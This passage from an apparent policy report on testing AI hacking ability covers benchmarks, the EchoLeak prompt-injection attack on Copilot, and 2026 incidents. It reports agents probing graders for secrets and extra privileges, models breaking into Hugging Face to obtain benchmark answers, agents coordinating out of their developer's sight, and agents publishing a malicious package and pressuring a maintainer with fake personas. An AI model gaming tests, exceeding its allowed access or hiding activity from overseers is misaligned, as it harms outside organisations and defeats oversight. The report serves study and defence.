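| Run code | Execute the attacker's own instructions | 18 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 was fairly close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes, but the difference was much larger in the later stages. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's agent software instead of their own. That run cost $17.80, compared with an average of $204 for Mythos Preview's runs.

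ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a flaw, because the patch shows where it is. It also does not test whether a model can turn an exploit into a usable weapon, for example by evading security software or handling an unknown browser version. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as success rates for real attacks.

### The US and UK assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In their tests, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model a month earlier. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American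 models averaged 76.2 per cent.

Part of K3's score came from early milestones. It did not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models that the institutes had tested earlier did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is the better evidence here.

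The institutes also combine each model's results into one score, using a method based on item response theory. Examiners developed this theory to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. On the institutes' scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds for model B = odds for model A × 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)

If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. The institutes drew a 95 per cent error bar around each score. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so its score came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider error bar than the others. A score based only on ExploitBench could be misleading if the model is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers.

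The American models ran without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3 still had its own, but they did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison is a reasonable measure of skill, but it understates how useful K3 would be to a criminal, who could download the whole model but would normally face safeguards on the American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

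The security company Irregular found a similar limit. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of long attacks better than earlier downloadable models but completed none of the company's challenges on real systems.

The July result was soon out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a leading American model from June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

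### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contains an intentional route to full control, has no defenders, and does not penalize the attacker for setting off alarms. For a harder test, UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders followed much of the standard advice on defending a network and did not plant a route through Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run.

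GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the UK's hardest cyber test, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

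Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. A company with alert defenders would probably be harder to break into, and a member of the public would find the model less willing to help. But Zero Energy's defences were fairly good for an ordinary organisation, and many hospitals and small agencies also have nobody watching their networks at night.

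### Tests that every model passes

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, so the result cannot distinguish a rate of 80 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent. It also cannot show which of the two Astra models is better at breaking into Zero Energy, because both succeeded every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show equally little about how close it came to succeeding.

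Item response theory gives a more exact account. In its simplest form, the information that one attempt provides about a model's ability is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is largest when *p* is one half. At 99 per cent, an attempt provides only about a twenty-fifth as much, so testers learn most from tasks that a model solves about half the time. As models improve, they have to keep replacing the tasks.

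A model reached the maximum score on ExploitBench less than four months after Lee and Brumley released their paper in May 2026. Alex Goryachev (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 4 September, scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for the model before it. A future model that is better at writing exploits could not score higher.

A test can stay useful for a while after models reach perfect scores if testers also record time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 to 15.4 hours and $168. For a defender, cost may matter more than time because it affects how many networks an attacker can afford to try.

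Some tests still have room at the top. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and a model may have to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty labels don't reliably predict how hard a challenge is for models, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. There are only seven elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The next large improvement could therefore appear at the elite level, although a model that solves none of the seven might still have a success rate as high as 35 per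 cent on similar challenges.

### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A model can also score well on ExploitBench if its training data included the answer. The flaws are public, and people have written articles about how to exploit some of them. Many of the patches also include a small program that triggers the flaw, so the early milestones are easier than they look.

Lee and Brumley made copying less useful by changing details between runs of the test. Their grader puts a random number in memory outside the sandbox and checks whether the exploit can read and return it. The grader repeats the check three times with new numbers and locations, and gives credit only if the exploit works each time. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, some leaked and others guessed, but none earned credit that way. Lee and Brumley think the models mostly remembered general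 techniques, as a human expert would, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorised answers.

Faulty scoring can reward a model for something other than hacking. In an early version of ExploitBench, a model could fake a crash by telling V8 to quit with the same code that a crash produces, or read the grader's secret numbers from a file. Lee and Brumley blocked both methods. They later found 19 cases in which an agent looked for information about the grader or tried to gain extra privileges, and two in which it tried to write to a forbidden folder. All of these attempts failed, but they suggest that an agent good enough to attack V8 will sometimes attack the test itself if the test is carelessly built.

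Scores also depend on the software around the model. Lee and Brumley added occasional prompts, such as reminders to submit partial work. With the prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models, with 13 points to Claude Mythos's 80. Giving Sonnet 5 additional attack software undermined the ranking. A model may therefore score low only because the testers used the wrong tools.

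*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST's CAISI, says that consistent methods for making benchmark evaluations valid and repeatable "are only beginning to emerge". It also warns that people often claim more than a benchmark measured, for example by treating accuracy on mathematics problems as a measure of general mathematical reasoning.

### How AI finds and repairs a flaw

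Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Suppose the help desk's mail software has a bug that lets a malformed attachment overwrite memory. Engineers already have two common ways to look for it.

A pattern scanner compares the program's code with a list of known mistakes, such as copying data without checking its length. It is fast, but it flags a lot of harmless code and misses mistakes that are not on the list. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of altered files and records which ones crash it. Every crash is real, but the fuzzer may rarely reach the code that contains the bug. If the program first checks that a file contains the right 32-bit checksum, a random guess will pass about once in 4.3 billion tries. Engineers can remove the check from a test copy, but first they have to know that it is blocking the fuzzer.

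Fuzzers also tend to miss flaws that do not cause a crash. Some flaws in V8 make it translate a web page's code incorrectly, and Lee and Brumley found that ordinary crash detectors usually miss them. A help desk that sends one claimant's record to another without crashing has the same kind of flaw.

An AI system can start by reading the code and forming a theory, perhaps that the program trusts the length stated in the attachment. It then writes an attachment with a false length and a correct checksum, and opens it in a copy of the program that reports memory errors. If the program reports no error, the system revises its theory. If it reports one, the system has confirmed the flaw and has an example that a human engineer can check.

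To repair the flaw, the system changes the code, opens the same attachment again, and runs the program's existing tests to check that nothing else has broken. It should also try variations on the attack, because a poor patch may block one bad attachment but leave the flaw in place. An engineer still needs to review the change. These methods work well together, and an AI system can run a scanner or fuzzer itself.

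For finding flaws, running the program appears to matter more than reading its code. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes tests in which the security company XBOW had AI models look for flaws in web applications. GPT-5.5 missed 10 per cent of the flaws, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it, mainly because it was better at proving flaws against the live application.

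### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. DARPA reported that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied 11 patches for them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

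Planting flaws let the organisers count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do for real flaws in a large program. But planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones programmers make by accident, so the 18 real flaws are important evidence that the systems' abilities extend beyond planted ones. The totals combine seven systems, so an agency that bought any one of them should expect it to find fewer flaws.

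A government could afford to check a great deal of software at $152 a task, but that price covers only the computing. Someone still has to confirm each report, accept the patch and distribute it to the program's users.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their own software first. The plan depends on defenders finding and repairing important flaws before attackers get a similar model. In July, UK AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks, so defenders had little time.

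Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Results from ExploitBench support the jump in exploitation. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run its own code, while the eight public models tested under the same conditions did this with none.

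XBOW's testers seem to disagree. According to Johnson, they thought Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. Both judgements can be right, because Epoch AI was asking how much better the model was than what came before, and a model can be very good at finding flaws without being much better than cheaper models and existing tools. The tests also differ, because taking over a browser engine and breaking into a website require different skills.

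How a model is used can matter as much as which model is used. Johnson reports an experiment in which Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects with teams of agents running on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. The agents that shared information also used more tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million), so they found about three times as many flaws per token.

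### The clearinghouse for flaws and patches

If several Glasswing members and federal agencies scan the same open-source library, its maintainers, who are often volunteers, may get the same report many times. They may also get hundreds of new reports in a week and have no way to tell which are urgent. Meanwhile, more and more people learn of flaws that should stay secret until they are repaired.

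Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first, help distribute the patches, and coordinate scanning so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt each other's work.

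Distributing patches is urgent because attackers can use them to locate the flaws they fix. In ExploitBench, which reproduces this situation, Mythos Preview received a patch and often built a working exploit for a few hundred dollars. A hospital that waits a month to install an update may therefore be in more danger after the patch appears than before. Another part of section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are often the slowest to install patches because they have few technical staff.

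The NSA's involvement could make companies reluctant to take part. Its experts know a lot about software flaws, but the agency also collects foreign intelligence, and unrepaired flaws can help it do so. The order does not specify how quickly the clearinghouse must tell a vendor about a flaw, or whether an agency may keep one secret.

### How to measure uplift

To decide whether AI is worth buying for this work, an agency needs to know its uplift, or how much better people do with it than without it. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure this, and invited comments until 22 February.

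A raw count of the flaws an AI system finds can overstate its uplift, because existing tools might have found many of the same ones. A fair experiment would randomly assign analysts to two groups and give both the same programs and the same amount of time. One group would use the new model, and the other would use the best existing tools, including fuzzers, scanners and older models. Reviewers who did not know which group had submitted each report would then confirm the flaws and check the patches.

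Suppose analysts with the new model find 12 flaws each on average, and the others find nine. The uplift is three flaws per analyst. Analysts vary a lot in skill, so the experiment also needs an error bar. If the standard deviation in each group is five flaws and each group has 20 people, the standard error of the difference is

√(5²/20 + 5²/20) ≈ 1.6

The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly zero to six flaws. The new model might provide twice the benefit the agency hoped for, or none. With 80 people in each group, the interval would shrink to about 1.5 to 4.5 flaws.

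The choice of comparison can change the result. Almost any AI system would look impressive if its users were compared with analysts who had no tools. But even an excellent new model may add little for analysts who already have a good one, which could explain Epoch AI's uncertainty about Mythos Preview. Likewise, a test of whether a model helps criminals should compare people who use it with people who have web search and the models that anyone can already download.

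A large experiment with skilled analysts is slow and expensive, and the model being tested may be out of date before the experiment ends. Benchmarks are much quicker, so testers will probably keep relying on them for most decisions. But a benchmark measures a model working alone, so it cannot show how much the model helps a person.

### What a high score leaves out

These tests measure how well a model can attack other systems. They don't measure whether an outsider can hijack the model, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the model itself is safe from attack. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw to exploit but no hostile text to resist. In Zero Energy, the agents attacked a network, but nobody tried to turn them against their operators.

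GLM-5.2 scored only 24 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests hacking ability, but none of the 31 public attacks in CAISI's HijackEval worked against it. An agency that used hacking ability as a general measure of security would have misjudged the model's resistance to these attacks.

A third property is how often a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden hacking requests in its set of jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The newer model is therefore harder to misuse when its safeguards are in place, although it is more dangerous without them. Neither figure predicts whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in an email, because the instruction might ask for something ordinary, such as sending a file, which a filter for hacking would not catch.

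## Incident reports from deployed and experimental systems

Incident reports can show whether weaknesses found in testing also occur outside tests, and sometimes reveal weaknesses that nobody had tested for. The most informative reports from 2025 and 2026 concern a flaw in a widely used office assistant, break-ins by attackers who used AI agents, and agents that attacked outsiders while taking a hacking test.

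### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a user's email and files to answer questions about them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could use Copilot to steal an organisation's data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to the recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved related material, including the attacker's email, and followed the instructions in it. It put confidential details into the web address of a picture in its answer. The recipient's software loaded the picture automatically, which sent those details to the attacker. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and the instructions told Copilot not to mention the email.

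The failure occurred inside the model's input, where the stranger's text sat beside the user's private documents and could direct what Copilot did with them. The boundary around the product itself held, since an outsider could not query Copilot. Microsoft had anticipated something like this, but Aim's attack got past all three of its controls: a program that screened incoming text for injected instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a control that blocked pictures from unapproved sites.

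The attacker needed the picture because Copilot could not send email. The help-desk agent can send email, so an attacker could tell it to put the data in its reply.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Microsoft tried a repair in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought this was very slow, and said it was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. By comparison, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

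Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content, and that customers can keep outside messages away from it in some settings. These changes close the routes that Aim used. Copilot can still receive trusted and untrusted text together, which Gruss called the basic design flaw.

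Microsoft said that the EchoLeak flaw had not affected any customers, and nobody has published evidence that a criminal used it. The case therefore shows that a deployed product was vulnerable, but it is not evidence that attackers were exploiting such products.

Similar flaws have appeared before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot that could leak data only after the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send data from the user's inbox to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no known victims. The weakness has appeared in two companies' products, which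 is good evidence that it is systemic.

Google searched public websites for injected instructions that people had already planted. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search used a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month and excluded social media. According to SecurityWeek, Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, and some malicious attacks. A few pages told an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought this was unlikely to work. The search looked for known patterns on public pages, so it would have missed a carefully worded private email like Aim's.

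### AI agents in the hands of attackers

Evidence of real attacks is much stronger for AI that people use against others. On 30 November 2026, CISA published an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that use AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) names five, including ARTEX and Cairn. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of the software began as a tool for defenders.

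CISA states that these frameworks do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. They let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes. Google's researchers described a case in which attackers' agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the whole operation took less than six hours.

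The help desk's threat model already covers attacks like these, but its estimates of their likelihood may be badly out of date. A criminal who spends two working days on each target can attack 100 organisations in a year of 200 working days, and will probably choose the richest. If agents cut the work to one hour per target, the same criminal can attack 1,600 organisations a year, working eight hours a day. A small agency that put off patching its mail server because it assumed nobody would bother to attack it has reason to reconsider.

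Most of CISA's advice would have been familiar ten years ago. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, install patches promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, give each account as few rights as possible, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. It also tells them to watch for sudden bursts of activity. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) says that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed, which should make them easier to notice. But Amazon executives told DiMolfetta that such attackers can also blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

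The alert is strong evidence that conventional defences still matter, because it comes from people who respond to real intrusions, but it is weaker evidence that attackers have no new techniques. CISA can describe only the intrusions that someone noticed, and defenders are more likely to notice methods they already know. The capability tests also show that the best models can do much more than reuse old methods, so the attackers in the alert may not yet have made full use of these models.

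### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during hacking tests. The testers had asked the agents to break into something, but not into real companies' systems.

Hugging Face, the victim in the OpenAI case, was the first to announce it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agent.

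On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity internally. But according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), Hugging Face had contained the break-in five days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing.

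OpenAI later said that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, before the break-in, the models had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left access open.

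In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

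In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Meta confirmed its incident after The Information reported it. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta says that the evaluation company Irregular mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Meta did not name the victim. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems.

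UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of a closed test environment. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by agents running on Mythos 5 and two by an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

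In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented people to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and left accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that some incidents had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being careful.

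### Harm without an attacker

Under the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident is one in which the AI system is the source of the harm and neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it to act as it did. The agencies count actions that result from prompt injection or a backdoor as instructed. If a criminal had used EchoLeak against Copilot, that would have been an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

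A threat model built around outside attackers does not cover control incidents. During these tests, nobody was attacking the developers, and the agents had permission to hack. The property at risk belonged to other companies, so it would not have appeared on the developer's list of assets. An analyst at OpenAI could have completed a STRIDE table and tested every control without considering whether the agent might break into Hugging Face.

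Anthropic similarly says that it now has to change how it models the threats from a test range that looks safe because it contains only fictional companies.

The conventional threat model worked better for the organisations that were attacked. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the agent as they would any other outside intruder. The volunteer who rejected the malicious code was following ordinary good practice. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, which the victims could have prevented by following CISA's recommendations.

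An operator can add the agent to its list of possible attackers and also treat outbound internet traffic as crossing a trust boundary. The federal guidance recommends limiting agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible. It also advises developers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

It can be hard to tell which actions were uninstructed. Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to break into a company and did not say which systems were off limits. The model found a real company with the right name and attacked it. The guidance covers this case because it includes implicit limits, but somebody has to decide what a reasonable agent should have understood.

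### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic had tested these models extensively before the incidents came to light, but it acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this serious. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting signs about whether the environment was real.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in its later assessment, which found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

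Experiments on the Mythos 5 run support this change. Researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the run were much more likely to judge it real.

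Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A lower rate may therefore mean that a model behaves more safely, or only that it responds differently to a simulation.

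Some of Anthropic's monitors had the same weakness as the models. The company tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 run because they judged from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other new monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught all the main incidents.

### The limits of incident evidence

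Incident reports are poor evidence of how often something happens, because the reported rate depends on what the reporter counts. The table gives four rates of unauthorised action by agents in hacking tests. The last two come from AISI's figures for each model.

| Test runs | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
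| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 3% |

Anthropic's total covers many different kinds of tests. AISI's runs all used one hard challenge with open internet access, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. The runs were also not independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. None of these rates applies to an agent doing ordinary office work.

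The public has no count of attacks on government. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. Without the number of attempts, including those that failed or that nobody noticed, no one can judge how well the agencies' defences worked.

Public databases can count the same incident twice and give conflicting accounts of it. The OECD's database of AI incidents has at least two entries for the Meta case, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model modified the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Official records of software flaws can be too short to classify.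 Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes another data leak in Copilot to "command injection", which may or may not mean prompt injection.

Several of the summer's incidents also share a cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by one partner, and treats them more as a problem with the supply of tests than as four separate failures. That partner, Irregular, also worked on Meta's test, but its involvement does not explain the incidents at OpenAI or AISI.

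Disclosure depends heavily on who looks for incidents and who chooses to publish them. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went back and searched, and the victims it reached had not known about them. A developer that never searches has nothing to report and may look safer than one that does. Disclosures also vary in detail. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run, while Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to question Meta's safeguards, and others have called for new rules.

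Companies have reasons to understate an incident, but also some reason to exaggerate it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, since the victim detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI took responsibility. The Hugging Face case is the best documented of the incidents because two companies with different interests have described it. In the AISI case, the code-hosting service GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

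Outsiders have little to check an account against when only the developer has described the incident. Anthropic's change of explanation shows how wrong a first account can be, even when the company publishes a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate their incidents, and AISI plans to do the same. Anthropic's agreement lets its employees share confidential information with METR. It also covers transcripts from outside the incident period, so METR can look for cases the company's searches missed.

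## Proposals for how federal testing should work

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September 2026 that METR examined the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it to. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightly controls which testers can use its unreleased models. METR may publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements cover other parts of its work. The developer therefore decides who investigates, and it has a say in what the public learns. Most proposals for federal testing would take some of that control away from developers, but they differ on who should have it instead.

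### CAISI's request for advice on agents

On 8 January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists three kinds of risk. Attackers can expose a model to hostile data during training or use. A supplier can plant a backdoor. A model that nobody has tampered with can also cause harm, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. CAISI asked only about agents that can change something outside themselves, such as the help desk, which sends email. It told respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. The request therefore covers almost exactly what Executive Order 14409 left out when it set up tests of hacking skill five months later.

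CAISI asked how to assess a particular agent, how an operator could undo an agent's unwanted actions, and what developers should tell the companies that build on their models. It also asked which of those disclosures might create new vulnerabilities, but it did not propose a testing programme.

One of the more detailed replies came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank. Federal agencies already use penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends extending these tests to prompt injection, misuse of an agent's tools, attacks that spread from one agent to another, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the notes an agent keeps for later tasks. An agency would have to test an agent before authorising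 it and again after any significant change to the model or its settings. If the help desk's vendor switched to a new model, the agency would have to repeat the hijacking tests even though it had changed nothing itself.

Small agencies seldom have staff who can do this, so FDD wants CAISI to build a shared testing service, with the Energy Department's national laboratories as partners. It also wants agencies to begin by identifying the outcomes they cannot accept, using a method from Idaho National Laboratory. At the help desk, one such outcome might be the release of thousands of claimants' records. Engineers would trace every route to that outcome and close each one, perhaps by letting the agent's account open only one record per email. FDD accepts that this works only for outcomes people have thought of in advance, so it would add monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

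Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others asked in their replies for fixed rules outside the model, which would also limit the damage from attacks that testers miss.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and its rivals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025 to make testing compulsory. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for the most powerful AI models within 90 days. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

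The bill would also give the testers unusually deep access. According to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to supply materials on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data. The bill would restrict deployment too. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes standardised and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an incident. Each year the Energy Department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight.

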